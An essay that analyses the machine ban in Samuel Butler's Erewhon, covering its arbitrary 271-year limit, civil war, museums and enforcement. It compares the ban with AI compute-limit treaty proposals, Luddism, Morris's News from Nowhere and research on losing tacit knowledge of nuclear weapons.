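People who want to halt the development of advanced AI have the same difficulty in drawing a line, and some of them have also chosen a number. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research organisation. It would prohibit anyone from training a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations, or basic arithmetical steps. They would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can confidently predict that before training it, whereas computation is fairly easy to define and measure. They expect models below the limit to be safe with 2025 methods, and they set it low because nobody knows where the danger begins. Training DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took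 about three times as much computation as the limit allows. Unlike the Erewhonians, they would let people go on using the models they already had. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) lists proposals with hard limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference.

Such limits are usually criticised for going out of date. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁴ operations today would need about 4 × 10²¹ in five years, which is below even the 10²² at which their draft treaty would start to monitor training. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that, as the amount shrinks, finding hidden computers will be the first part of enforcement to fail. *Beyond Training* (2026) describes a gap that exists already. The training limits now in law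 leave out the computation used to run a finished model, and developers can use more of it to make up for less training. To keep its limit from going out of date, the draft treaty restricts research into better methods and lets a technical body change the limit. Erewhon had less need to revise its number, because a machine's date of invention never changes and, while the law forbids improvements, the machine should not change much either.

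### A number that all parties could accept

Another argument for an arbitrary line is that people can agree on it and then check whether anyone has crossed it. The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that bargainers often settle on an outcome because it stands out, like a round number or a river on a map. He called such an outcome a focal point. Each side expects the other to stop there, and a side that retreats past it has no obvious place to stop next. One of his examples was poison gas in the Second World War. Everyone can understand a limit of no gas, but allowing some gas leads to arguments about how much and where.

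The number 271 does very badly on this test. Two Erewhonians who had to guess each other's choice would have said three hundred, or perhaps a hundred, but never 271. The mangle was what stood out to them. Anyone who had lived through the dispute knew that the number was chosen to settle the mangle's case, and that lowering it by even a year or two would reopen that long argument. Once the country had adopted the figure, people could also defend it as the existing law without remembering how they had arrived at it.

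The oddness of the number may even have helped the parties agree. Accepting the professor's figure of three hundred would have looked like surrender, whereas neither side had started from 271. The number was also hard to attack because it rested on no principle that an opponent could refute. This is speculation, since the narrator reports only that all parties agreed to the limit.

Civil war followed despite the agreement. According to the narrator, the machinists fought to bring the machines back, and he never mentions a faction that wanted a different limit, such as 250 or 290 years. The parties seem to have agreed on the limit without really settling whether there should be one.

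### The professors of Inconsistency and Evasion

After the anti-machinists won the war, they no longer needed anyone's consent to a compromise, and the narrator is surprised that they left any mechanical appliances in the country. He believes they would have left none if the Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion had not objected to carrying the new principles "to their legitimate conclusions".

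These professors taught at the Colleges of Unreason, and the narrator explains the thinking behind their subjects in chapter XXI. They hold that life would be intolerable if people were guided by reason alone, because relying on it tempts them to draw hard and fast lines. They believe that "extremes are alone logical, but they are always absurd," and that an illogical middle position is better than an absurd extreme. They also warn that the greatest follies are those that people can seemingly defend perfectly with reason.

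The treatise illustrated their point. Its logic led to the abolition of every tool, but its author knew that this would be fatal and compromised. If the Colleges had the same rules in his day, he had passed an examination in Inconsistency before he took his degree, and he seems to have applied some of what he learned. His followers had just won a long war on the strength of his argument and were presumably less willing to compromise.

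The doctrine is a better argument for stopping than for stopping at any particular point. A limit of fifty or five hundred years would also have been a mean between destroying nothing and destroying everything. The doctrine also fits awkwardly with the limit it helped to preserve, since 271 years is a hard and fast line. Perhaps the professors could accept that line because it so clearly didn't come from pure reason.

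The early scholars of the Colleges of Unreason may not deserve so much credit for saving the country's ploughs and spades. The narrator heard the story there from their successors, who would naturally have enjoyed telling it to a visitor. The victors also had a practical reason for restraint, since they needed tools to produce food. Still, a movement with no opponents left can do itself a great deal of damage before hunger forces it to stop, so it may well have helped that some respected people on the winning side were not ashamed of being inconsistent.

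The professors' talent could just as easily have worked against the ban, since students at the Colleges learn to find a pretext for disregarding even the clearest injunction. During the war, however, the professors' inconsistency helped the anti-machinists. They insisted that a party fighting to abolish modern machinery should use every known improvement in weapons, and a more consistent party might have lost.

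## The civil war and what the ban cost

Butler gives the civil war only a few sentences. In Chapter XXII of *Erewhon*, a reaction nearly succeeds, the fighting lasts many years and reportedly halves the population, and the victors are so severe that they "extirpated every trace of opposition". Chapter XXV adds that the "reactionary civil wars" nearly ruined the country, but the narrator declines to describe them. He names no battle or leader, and it is unclear whether there was one war or several. His informants were presumably all heirs of the winning side, since the winners had left nobody to tell the machinists' story.

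All parties had agreed on the 271-year limit while the engines were still running and the hardship was only a prediction in a book. Once the engines stopped and people experienced that hardship, many evidently changed their minds.

The narrator does not say who the machinists were, but the treatise suggests that colliers, stokers and engine drivers were a likely group. The professor called their work bondage, and the ban ended it by abolishing their jobs. They had more reason than most to want the engines back, and they knew how to run them.

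### New weapons in a war against machines

At the professors' insistence, the anti-machinists fought with the most modern weapons they could get, and people invented several new ones during the war, both offensive and defensive. Butler does not say which side the inventors were on, but the passage is about the anti-machinists, and it seems unlikely that only their enemies invented weapons. If the ban was already law by then, as the order of events suggests, the anti-machinists' inventors were breaking the law their army was fighting to enforce.

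The anti-machinists had little choice but to fight with newer weapons. If their army had given up every weapon less than 271 years old while its opponents kept theirs, it would probably have lost, and the ban would have ended with its defeat. The professor had described the same pressure in commerce, where a man who falls behind with his machines will be uncomfortable "and perhaps die", though death is much more likely in war.

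The new weapons also fit the professor's theory. He argues that animals advance by struggling with one another, and that machines, which cannot struggle by themselves, have got people to do it for them. People improve machines by competing with one another, whatever the aim, and they did so during the civil war even though they were fighting over whether to have machines at all.

The anti-machinists kept to their principles only after they won the war. By the time the narrator arrives, Erewhonians shoot birds with crossbows and arrows, and gunpowder is "unknown, or at any rate not in use". He never hears what became of the wartime weapons, but someone must have destroyed them or let them rot.

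The winners could hardly have disarmed while they still had a strong enemy at home. If the war had ended in a truce, each side would have suspected the other of keeping a hidden workshop, and neither could safely have scrapped its best weapons first. The winners' severity towards the losers may therefore have helped make the later disarmament possible. The mountains also helped by keeping foreign armies out.

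### The professor's forecast

The professor had warned that suddenly withdrawing steam power would cause anarchy, as though the population had doubled with no more food. He did not expect the country to simply return to the way it had lived before steam.

Suppose a country can feed ten million people without steam. Engines then drain its mines, drive its looms and carry its grain, and over several generations the population grows to twenty million. If the government scraps the engines, the country can feed only half its people. The towns would probably suffer first, because they grow little food and depend on transport. Horses can haul grain into a town, but they are slower than trains and eat part of what the land produces.

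The forecast closely matches the reported loss. A country whose population has doubled without any increase in food has to lose half its people to return to its earlier size, and the Erewhonians reportedly lost half. Butler may have intended the match, although nobody in the novel points it out. "One-half" may also be a rough guess rather than a count.

The narrator says that the civil war lasted many years and reduced the number of Erewhonians by half. Some of that reduction could have come from fewer births rather than from deaths. He does not mention famine or disease, or say how many people died in battle or how many machinists the victors killed after the fighting.

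The total cannot settle the question, because deaths in battle would leave fewer people to feed. In the example, hunger would have to kill six million people if the fighting killed four million, or nine million if the fighting killed one million, before there was enough food for the remaining ten million. But armies also burn crops and take men away from farms, so the war would have made the shortage worse.

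This uncertainty affects any judgment of who was to blame. The anti-machinists could say that the ban would have caused only temporary hardship if the machinists had accepted it, and that the rebels were responsible for the deaths. The machinists could reply that millions would have starved even without a war. The forecast, which came from the author of the ban, supports the machinists.

The professor wrote in chapter XXIV that rebelling against the machines would cause "infinite suffering", and in chapter XXV that people had to choose between much present suffering and gradual replacement by machines. But he was forecasting the effects of withdrawing steam suddenly, and he never considered a slower withdrawal. If deaths exceeded births by one per cent of the population each year, the population would halve in about seventy years, and the country could retire its engines at the same rate.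 He wanted people to act quickly because they were becoming more dependent on machines, but a plan like this would have steadily reduced their dependence. A better objection for him to make would be political, since the machinists would have had seventy years to get the law repealed.

### Jevons and the coal mines

Butler's contemporaries had their own reasons to worry about losing steam power. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons warned that Britain's prosperity depended on cheap coal and that without coal the country would fall back into "the laborious poverty of early times". The population had grown rapidly since the steam engine came into use. Until about 1820 the farming and manufacturing populations grew at about the same rate, but after that there were too many farm workers, and only the towns and the coal and iron districts had room to grow. Jevons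 argued that Britain would have too many people as soon as its prosperity stopped growing.

Jevons and the professor describe much the same danger, that a country's population will grow because of a power source and then be impossible to support without it. They differ over how fast this would happen. Jevons expected coal to become more expensive as miners dug deeper, and he dismissed the popular notion that the mines would one day be empty and leave cold and darkness over a "depopulated country". He calculated that the average mine would be 4,000 feet deep if consumption kept growing at the same rate for a little over a century. He thought emigration would help for a time, but that the British would eventually have to accept poverty or see their young people leave every year.

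The Erewhonians had no such time, because they gave up their engines by law. They also had nowhere to send their surplus people, since high mountains surrounded them and the narrator hears of no colonies. Jevons did not think legislation could help Britain, writing that restrictive laws "may mar but cannot mend the natural course of industrial development". But he was considering laws to save coal for later use, whereas the Erewhonians wanted to stop using engines altogether.

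In prison in chapter VIII, less than a day after entering Erewhon, the narrator tries to explain why a people who once had steam engines now have almost no machinery. He first concludes that they must have exhausted their coal and iron mines, or come so close that only the highest nobility can use either material. This is a poor guess, since his hosts in a mountain hut had cut their meat with a butcher's knife at breakfast that morning.

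The narrator's guess that the country had run out of coal was natural for an Englishman of his time. The Victorian Web describes the debate about coal exhaustion as already decades old in 1865. There is no evidence that Butler took the idea from Jevons, and he needed only to have heard of the debate. The narrator calls it the only solution he could think of, but later finds that he was "entirely mistaken", because the country still had coal and had chosen to stop burning it.

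### Erewhon four or five centuries later

The country the narrator describes does not look ruined. The people are healthy, strong, good-looking and polite, and they have long been used to living without machines. The roads are good and the inns clean. Near the capital the fields are in "the highest conceivable cultivation", and the city has great towers and buildings like palaces. In the provincial prison the narrator eats varied, wholesome food and drinks good red wine.

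He saw less of Erewhon than this suggests. During most of the month's journey to the capital, his escort kept him blindfolded each day from morning until they reached an inn in the evening. He knew that the country was level, the roads were good and the carriage crossed several large rivers, but he could not see how people lived along the way. He knows the country mostly from a mountain district, a series of inns, a rich merchant's house and a university town.

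The ban's lasting losses are easier to find. The narrator's carriage covers thirty to thirty-five miles a day, with a fresh horse each morning, whereas a train at thirty miles an hour would have needed little more than an hour. He crosses the large rivers by ferry, although the railways must once have had some quicker way over them. The only clocks and watches are in museums. In the merchant's drawing room the narrator misses the sight of a piano, and the ladies make music by beating bronze gongs more or less at random.

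Erewhonians remained unequal after the ban. They still rank men by how much horse-power their money could buy. The narrator's host, who made a fortune on the capital's stock exchange, is worth at least 500,000 horse-power. The writer who defended machines as human limbs began this custom, and it has lasted four or five centuries even though the country rejected his conclusion.

### Did the ban make Erewhonians healthy?

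The narrator's praise for Erewhonian health is the hardest to interpret, because illness is a crime there. On his first day he meets two people who look unwell, both waiting to see a magistrate. Later he hears coughing and groaning over the wall of the prison garden, and learns that the two are serving long sentences with hard labour. In the capital he watches a judge sentence a dying man of twenty-three to hard labour for life for having consumption. The man has already been in prison fourteen times for various illnesses, and until recently the penalty would have been death.

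Anyone who is ill and still free has good reason to hide it. When a man feels slightly unwell, his wife may say that he has stolen a pair of socks, which polite people understand to mean that he is unwell. The narrator notices that his host's eyes are yellowish, but even the man's moral doctor is too well-bred to mention it. A visitor would see apparently healthy people everywhere, because the sick are either in prison or hiding their illness.

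The same problem affects his report that the poor are clean and tidy. Poverty is also an offence, so a poor Erewhonian would be taking a risk by looking poor. The narrator himself narrowly escaped being punished for being poor when he arrived without money.

Some of the good health may be real. Erewhonians do a great deal by hand and on foot, and the narrator calls them hardy and "capable of great endurance". The writer who defended machines had feared that they would let weaker people survive and pass on their weakness, so he would have expected abolition to strengthen the population. But if his theory were right, the laws against illness would have a similar effect, and the narrator gives no way to separate the two. The feeling behind those laws may be much older than the ban. In the mountains, the narrator passes ancient statues that the Erewhonians put up to appease the gods of deformity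 and disease, where they once sacrificed ugly people from a neighbouring tribe.

The good roads and rich farmland are equally doubtful as benefits of the ban. The broad, level road into the capital is an old railway line without its rails, so its quality is the work of machine-age engineers. Farmers may cultivate the land carefully simply because the country needs the food. In the valleys near the border, they plant every ledge with fruit and nut trees, and the narrator thinks the country "full to overflowing".

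That remark also suggests that the population had largely recovered from the war. A population can double in four hundred years by growing less than 0.2 per cent a year. But if Erewhon could feed only half its former people without steam, its farmers must have found other ways to grow more food, or the narrator wrongly assumed that the whole country was as crowded as a few valleys. He never gives a population figure.

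The best argument for the ban is that it ended the life the professor called bondage. Nobody in Erewhon spends his days shovelling coal into an engine, and the narrator describes no factory towns. But he hardly ever talks to labourers about their work, so it is unclear whether the people who would have done such jobs are better off.

### More than 271 years lost?

The 271-year limit does not easily explain how far back Erewhon has gone. If England had scrapped everything invented in the 271 years before 1872, it would still have had gunpowder, printing and early watches. On his first day the narrator places the Erewhonians no later than the thirteenth century, at least three hundred years before that cutoff. His comparison is rough, and a teacher soon visits him with a printed book. Still, the Erewhonians do not use gunpowder and regard even an old-fashioned watch as contraband.

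Erewhonian inventors may have worked faster than European ones. According to Chapter IX, the country's mechanical knowledge was far beyond England's and advancing with "prodigious rapidity", so its inventors could have produced in 271 years most of what took Europeans much longer. If so, the country lost only what the 271-year limit required it to destroy.

The victors' behaviour suggests that the country also lost machines the age limit would have allowed. According to chapter XXII, they wrecked all the more complicated machines, regardless of age, so even one three hundred years old would have been destroyed. They also burned books and workshops, and the war may have killed craftsmen who had not yet trained a successor. The Erewhonians spent several years bargaining over the exact age limit, but after the war it may have protected very little.

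### Machine-breaking in England

English machine-breakers had a much narrower aim than the Erewhonians, and the state opposed them. The Luddites were textile workers who destroyed machines they blamed for low wages and lost work. According to The National Archives' *Record revealed*, their attacks began in Nottinghamshire in 1811 and spread to Yorkshire and Lancashire the next year. They continued on and off until 1816. The government sent troops and made machine-breaking a capital crime. The authorities hanged seventeen men at York in January 1813. According to the Victorian Web, three were hanged for murdering a mill owner named Horsfall, and fourteen for taking part in an attack on another mill or in related activities. Lord Liverpool, the prime minister, held that the legislature should not interfere in such cases but leave everything "to find its own level", although in practice it interfered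 a good deal on behalf of the machines' owners.

The Swing riots of 1830 were a revolt of farm labourers, who mainly attacked threshing machines because threshing by hand had given them winter work. The Bristol Radical History Group's *Tolpuddle and Swing* conservatively estimates that over 400 machines were destroyed and about 350 cases of arson took place between January 1830 and September 1832. Nearly 2,000 trials followed. Courts imprisoned 644 people, transported nearly 500 to Australia and sentenced 252 to death, of whom 19 were executed. The encyclopedia entry *Swing riots* gives the same number of executions and 481 transported, but counts more than 700 prisoners and over 1,400 separate incidents. It also lists higher wages and lower tithes (payments to the Church) among the rioters' aims.

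The English labourers broke machines to protect their living, whereas the Erewhonian ban took away the living of anyone who worked with the outlawed machines, including washerwomen who used a prohibited kind of mangle. The labourers also knew which machines were hurting them and how, while the Erewhonians destroyed even machines that the professor considered harmless. The English government could end the riots with troops and the courts because most people with property or power supported it. In Erewhon the machines' supporters were strong enough to fight for years and nearly win.

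### Giving up machines without a law

In Morris's *News from Nowhere* (1890), a communist England of the future gives up many of its machines without a ban. Like Erewhon, it has been through a civil war, but the two sides fought over property and equality, not machinery. The war lasted about two years, and they destroyed an enormous quantity of goods and tools. In the half-century after the change to communism, people quietly dropped one machine after another, with the excuse that machines could not make works of art. Machines could by then have done nearly all the necessary work, but people gave them up because they had come to enjoy working by hand.

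In William Morris's *News from Nowhere*, people had to relearn many basic skills after the change. Some country people had even forgotten how to bake bread, and their loaves had come by train from London. Townspeople who moved to the country learned farming by watching the machines, and old labourers taught young ones to use a saw and a plane. The Erewhonians may have lost similar skills during their age of steam, and they would have had to recover them during a food shortage and a war.

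Morris's people need no law against machines because they have abolished buying and selling. A potter can give up machines and work slowly without fearing competitors, since nobody sells pots. In Morris's story, competition ends before people give up the machines, but ending it takes a civil war.

Morris's society would not have satisfied the professor, because its people still use "immensely improved machinery" for any work they would find irksome to do by hand, and none of their customs prevents them from improving it further.

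## Burned books, museums and the survival of mechanical knowledge

After the civil war the anti-machinists tried to destroy the knowledge of machines along with the machines. They burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics, and according to chapter XXII they believed this had cut out the mischief "root and branch". The narrator grants that they spared no effort, but adds that such work "can never be perfectly achieved". When he arrives, he is surprised by how many machine parts the museums hold and how completely scholars have worked out their uses.

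Books are hard to eradicate because a single overlooked copy can preserve the text. Suppose the country had a thousand copies of a manual on steam engines, and each had a 99 per cent chance of being found and burned. About ten copies would survive on average, and the chance that all of them would be burned is about one in 23,000.

The narrator never mentions that anyone found such a manual, however. He says that students had *rediscovered* the uses of the machines, which they would hardly have needed to do if they had the instructions. Burning the books may therefore have worked better than wrecking the machines. But the antiquaries knew how the ancients had made light gases, which helped the narrator with his balloon. This suggests that something written survived, since they are unlikely to have learned it from a rusty fragment.

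The victors also spared the treatise that had won them the argument. It was still in print centuries later, since the copy an antiquary gave the narrator was a reprint. Its long classification of machines could have helped anyone trying to identify a strange piece of metal. Although the victors had supposedly removed every trace of opposition, the writings of the man who defended machines as human limbs evidently survived too, because the narrator quotes him at length.

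### The antiquaries

The search for the machines began two or three centuries after the ban, when nobody wanted them back. Scholars looked for fragments and for whole machines that people might have hidden, and wrote "numberless treatises" about them. The narrator says they felt about the machines as an English antiquarian feels about Druidical monuments or flint arrowheads.

The study of old machines had become respectable. The narrator's friend at the Colleges of Unreason warns him that the country's most learned antiquary on machines is rather dangerous, but only because the man once tried to introduce an adverb into the hypothetical language. According to the sequel, the antiquaries' work never reached the masses.

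The narrator is a better witness here than usual, because he came from a country that had steam engines and clocks and could tell whether the scholars understood what such machines were for. But he did not know the technical terms, so he could not judge whether anyone in Erewhon could have made an engine.

### A room full of broken engines

The narrator sees his first Erewhonian museum in chapter VII, a few hours after he reaches his first town. The large room contains skeletons, stuffed birds and stone carvings, but broken machinery takes up most of the space. He notices a cylinder and piston from a steam engine, a broken flywheel, part of a crank, and a very old carriage with wheels made for iron rails. One case holds several clocks and two or three watches. Everything seems to be several hundred years old, and the larger pieces have labels and their own cases. He cannot read the labels,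 but he decides that the collection is kept "not for instruction, but curiosity". What he later learns at the Colleges confirms this.

This was a small mountain town, which he compares to Domodossola or Faido in the Alps. The capital had a collection too, and there were presumably many others.

A museum like this helps to preserve a ban, because officials can't enforce a law against things that nobody recognises. The magistrate confirms what he has found by comparing the narrator's watch with the old ones in the case. A country that had melted down every fragment might, after a few centuries, have let a watch through as jewellery. The labels and cases also remind people that their ancestors had these machines and gave them up, so nobody can mistake the lack of them for ignorance. The narrator works this out in prison from the care taken over the specimens.

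The museum is much worse at explaining why the machines were abolished. The professor feared what engines would become, and visitors can't see that in a rusty flywheel on the floor. If anything, the flywheel makes the danger look silly. Visitors would see scrap unless they had read his treatise, in which case they might see the ancestor of a future master race.

The machine parts in the room also preserve designs. In a steam engine, steam pushes a piston along a cylinder, a crank turns this back-and-forth motion into rotation, and a heavy flywheel keeps the rotation even. This one provincial museum had a piston, a cylinder, a flywheel and part of a crank. The narrator mentions no boiler or valves, but a part missing in one town might turn up in another. An antiquary who visited enough museums could have drawn a complete engine from a dozen broken ones.

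A government whose only aim was to prevent machines from returning would have destroyed the fragments as it found them. The Erewhonians kept them in museums, evidently relying on nobody wanting the machines back. This was a reasonable assumption after two or three centuries, but later generations might want machines again, and they would be able to study the designs in the museums' glass cases.

### The philosopher's microscope

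The microscope in chapter XXVII is difficult to fit into the history of the ban. The narrator sees this powerful instrument in the country's chief museum, where the authorities date it to about the time of the philosopher who argued for the rights of vegetables, and some think he worked with it himself.

The narrator says that the Erewhonians were still uncivilised some 2,500 years before his visit. A prophet then persuaded them to stop eating meat, and the philosopher appeared six or seven hundred years after the prophet's death. If the prophet lived soon after the uncivilised period, the philosopher and his microscope date from about 1,800 or 1,900 years before the visit. The ban came four or five hundred years before the visit, and its 271-year limit reached back to 671 or 771 years before the visit. On these figures, the microscope was more than a thousand years too old to be destroyed.

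Microscopes should therefore have been legal, and we might expect a people so interested in health to use them. Yet the narrator mentions only this one, as a relic. The dates would be consistent if the prophet came much later. Civilisation advanced gradually before him, and if that took about 1,030 to 1,230 years, or longer, the philosopher would fall within the period of forbidden inventions. Nothing in the text rules this out, but the narrator gives little sign that he is skipping a millennium.

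The microscope's presence in a museum is weak evidence that it was banned, since museums also keep legal objects that belonged to famous people. The victors may also have destroyed microscopes of any age because they were complicated machines. But Butler probably didn't check the microscope's age against his 271-year limit. He seems to have added the chapter in 1901, nearly thirty years after he invented the limit, and he needed a microscope so that his philosopher could compare the germs of plants and animals.

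### Could a country forget how to build a bomb?

Some mechanical knowledge lay in the engineers' skills of hand and eye, though the anti-machinists assumed it was all in books, machines and workshops. Sociologists call this tacit knowledge, and Physics Today's *Learning to Build the Bomb* quotes a definition of it as knowledge "that has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly". People pass it on by working together, so it can be lost within a couple of generations if nobody practises it.

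The definition comes from Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who asked in a 1995 article, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), whether the world could lose the ability to make nuclear weapons. They argued that if all design and production stopped for perhaps two generations, later engineers could not simply copy the surviving bombs and diagrams. The engineers would have to reinvent much of the technology, which might be no easier than inventing it had been. The usual view is that nobody can uninvent the bomb, because the physics is in every library. MacKenzie and Spinardi accepted that the physics would survive but doubted that it was enough.

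Part of their evidence was that brilliant physicists had badly underestimated the job. In May 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought three experienced men and about as many younger ones could probably solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory, made that autumn, provided for 43 people, including five secretaries. Less than three years later the technical staff was about 3,000. Most of the unexpected work was practical, such as casting explosives without cracks or bubbles and finding crucibles that could hold molten plutonium.

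MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of weapons laboratories, most of them American. By then designers had computer programs of up to a million lines, but they did not think the programs could replace judgment. They considered a prediction pretty good if the actual explosion came within 25 per cent of it. One said that a new designer took five years to become useful, and another that proper training could take ten. One had tried to put everything he knew into a secret textbook and found that he couldn't. They estimated that the United States had only about fifty to seventy good designers in the late 1980s.

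The history of other countries' bombs gives some idea of how much a written design is worth.

| Country | What its designers had to start from | Start of programme to first test |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Nuclear physics, with no earlier bomb | 1942–1945 |
| Soviet Union | A spy's detailed diagram and description of the American bomb | 1945–1949 |
| Britain | Several scientists who had worked at Los Alamos, and a manual written from memory | 1947–1952 |
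| France | No known design to copy | 1955–1960 |
| China | Some shredded but legible Soviet notes | about 1955–1964 |

The Soviet Union had the diagram, Stalin's full support and the knowledge that the bomb worked, but it still took slightly longer than the Americans to build one. Its scientists had to repeat the calculations and experiments. The British set out to copy the same bomb but altered its core twice, partly because they thought it unsafe for an aircraft to take off with a fully assembled weapon. A few months before their first test, they were filling gaps in the explosive with adhesive tape.

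These dates don't measure how long it takes to relearn a design, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or uranium. For this reason, MacKenzie and Spinardi declined to give a figure. They expected only that after a long enough break the effort would be "quite considerable", even for people with detailed records.

### Objections to uninvention

MacKenzie and Spinardi raised several of the objections themselves. Their interviewees had an interest in stressing experience, since many were resisting a ban on nuclear tests. However, the minority who favoured a ban also thought that tacit knowledge mattered. People who know that a thing is possible will work at it with more confidence than its inventors could. They can borrow skills from related fields, such as nuclear power and the manufacture of armour-piercing charges. They might also settle for something cruder than any government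 has yet chosen to build.

An American experiment of the 1960s suggests how far beginners can get with texts alone. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no knowledge of weapons to design a credible bomb from unclassified material. They succeeded, but they only had to produce a design, not cast the explosives or machine the plutonium, which was the sort of work that had greatly increased the staff at Los Alamos.

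The best real case of lost manufacturing skill is more recent and involves a secret material in some American warheads, code-named Fogbank. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes how the government closed the plant that made it after finishing the last warhead of one type in 1989, then decided in 2000 to resume production. Most of the original makers were no longer available, so their successors reconstructed the process from records and built a new plant. Their Fogbank was purer than the original and did not work as intended, because the warhead depended on an impurity that the old process had left in. They did not have an approved process until 2008.

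It thus took about eight years' work to make up for eleven years' neglect, in a rich country that had kept the records. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* points out, however, that officials had used the loss of Fogbank to argue for designing new warheads, when they only needed to give some priority to making the material again. Both points are fair. The knowledge could be recovered, but the organisation that recovered it had money, the old records and samples of the original product to compare with the new one.

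Others doubt that forgetting matters much. Common Dreams' *Not Stuck With Nuclear Weapons* argues that people abandon a technology when it stops being useful, and that a bad idea can stay in the library without doing any harm. This describes the mood of the Erewhonian antiquaries well but does not explain it. Steam engines were still useful in Erewhon, since a farmer hauling grain by horse would have benefited from a railway. People did without one because of a law and feelings that their ancestors had fought over.

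Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, combines the two views. He treats the loss of tacit knowledge as only one part of "unmaking" a weapons complex, along with breaking up its institutions and supplies and changing what the weapons mean to people. By this measure the Erewhonians were thorough. They got rid of the workshops and the engineers' trade, and over two or three centuries the steam engine went from being a cause of civil war to something like a Druid's stone. The museums probably helped change what the machines meant, because it is hard to feel strongly about objects displayed alongside skeletons and stuffed birds.

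### What the antiquaries could have recovered

NASA engineers have attempted a task close to the one an Erewhonian antiquary would have faced. The F-1 engine powered the Saturn V moon rocket, which last flew in 1973. Four decades later a young team wanted to learn how the engine worked. The drawings were still on file, but workers had built each engine by hand, with quirks that nobody had written down. According to the Space.com article *Blast from the Past*, the team removed one gas generator, the part that drives the fuel pumps, from an engine in storage and another from a nearly pristine engine belonging to the Smithsonian's air and space museum. Before they could fire one for twenty seconds in January 2013, they had to make new tools for taking an engine apart and recreate every seal and gasket. Some veterans of the original company were still alive to advise them.

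So a museum piece can return to use, but the NASA team had whole engines, complete drawings, modern factories and witnesses still alive after forty years. The Erewhonians had broken and rusted parts. The narrator mentions no manuals, and the last engineers had been dead for well over a century when the search began.

The antiquaries also could not experiment. The narrator's comparison with flint arrowheads is apt here. MacKenzie and Spinardi mention archaeologists who believe they have recovered the Stone Age skill of shaping flints. Nobody can be sure that their method is the original one, but they learned it by striking flints. An Erewhonian who built a small engine to learn about steam would have been committing a crime, so the antiquaries could only look, measure and read.

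The Erewhonians could have learned a good deal from the old machines in their museum. They could have worked out what each part did and how the parts fitted together. They could have counted the teeth on a clock's wheels and calculated how fast each wheel turned. They knew roughly how big a cylinder should be and what metal it was made of. Most importantly, they knew that engines had worked, which the first inventors had to find out.

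The Erewhonians could not have learned how to bore a cylinder by examining one. Boring had been a serious obstacle in England, where James Watt struggled to get cylinders round enough to hold steam until John Wilkinson, an ironmaster, bored them with a machine he had developed for cannon. The Erewhonians no longer used gunpowder, so they had no cannon-makers to learn from. They also could not have told by looking how to temper a watch spring or how thick a boiler had to be for safety. They would have learned some of this from boiler explosions. The old iron might also have owed its strength to an impurity that the founders never noticed, just as Fogbank, a material used in American nuclear warheads, depended on an unnoticed impurity. In that case, no treatise on the iron's function would have mentioned it.

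The trades that remained legal would have made up for part of the loss. Erewhon still had people who could make locks, knives, carriages, printed books and large bronze gongs, and a good smith could have made the rougher parts of an engine. With these craftsmen and the museum pieces, the country would probably have regained steam power much faster than it first acquired it, but probably not within a few years, even if the law had allowed it.

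Skill alone would also not have been enough. In *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a study for an American intelligence journal, Dennis writes that a country building a bomb needs money, materials, plants and institutions able to run a large construction project, as well as scientists. A railway needs much the same. Somebody would have to reopen the coal mines, build foundries and lay the track.

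MacKenzie and Spinardi compare the need for tacit knowledge to friction. It slows down people who try to rebuild a technology but doesn't stop them, and in a watchful world others might discover the attempt before it succeeded. In Erewhon this would have worked better against railways than against watches, since the government could hardly have overlooked a new coal mine and several hundred ironworkers. A patient craftsman could have spent years on failed attempts to make a watch in a back room, and gone to the museum whenever he needed to check the design.

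## How the ban on invention was enforced, and why a ban on meat failed

According to chapter IX of *Erewhon*, the law treats anyone who invents or improves a machine as a typhus patient, and Erewhonians regard typhus as one of the worst crimes. A craftsman caught making a watch would therefore have been tried for typhus. The narrator calls the charge an "avowed legal fiction", meaning that the law treats it as true although everyone knows the inventor isn't ill.

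The Erewhonians needed this fiction because their criminal courts try people for illness and bad luck, not for ordinary wrongdoing. In the Personal Bereavement Court, the narrator watches a man stand trial for losing his wife. A man who forges a cheque or commits a robbery goes to a hospital at public expense. If he is well off, he sends for a straightener, who treats bad conduct as a doctor treats disease, and his friends visit to ask how it happened. If the Erewhonians had classed invention with forgery, they would have shown inventors sympathy instead of punishing them.

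A straightener's treatment can be harsh. The narrator's host, a merchant, had to pay the state double the sum he had embezzled, live on bread and milk for six months and take a flogging every month for a year. But he kept his standing, and his callers were so kind after the eleventh flogging that he joked about doing wrong again. An Erewhonian with bronchitis, by contrast, gets prison and contempt. The lawmakers ensured that an inventor would be disgraced as well as hurt by calling him a typhus patient.

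They could also use existing courts and penalties. The narrator never learns the sentence for typhus, but a young man he sees tried for consumption gets hard labour for life. The judge refuses to consider how the prisoner became ill and asks only whether he is. An inventor tried on the same principle could not plead that he had meant well or that his machine did no harm.

The penalty makes more sense as a deterrent to inventors than to the sick, because people can choose not to invent. Nobody chooses to catch typhus, so people who do can only hide it, and the judge complains of physicians who practise in secret.

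### The narrator's watch

The narrator describes only one case under this law, his own. The magistrate is upset to find a watch on him, and calms down when the narrator signals that it can join the old ones in the museum. He still sends the narrator to prison, where he waits three months for the government to decide what to do. The narrator's language teacher tells him that the watch is the only thing against him and, if the narrator understands correctly, that the offence is almost as bad as having typhus. The teacher also expects the narrator's light hair to save him, because fair hair is very rare and greatly admired in Erewhon.

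The teacher turns out to be right. The council that discusses the case nearly has the narrator punished for being poor, but the Queen is curious to see him and persuades the King to grant him a pardon and a pension. On the road to the capital, graduates of the Colleges of Unreason reassure him about the watch. They say offences of this kind are "now so unheard of" that the law can be lenient towards a stranger, especially one with a good physique and beautiful hair.

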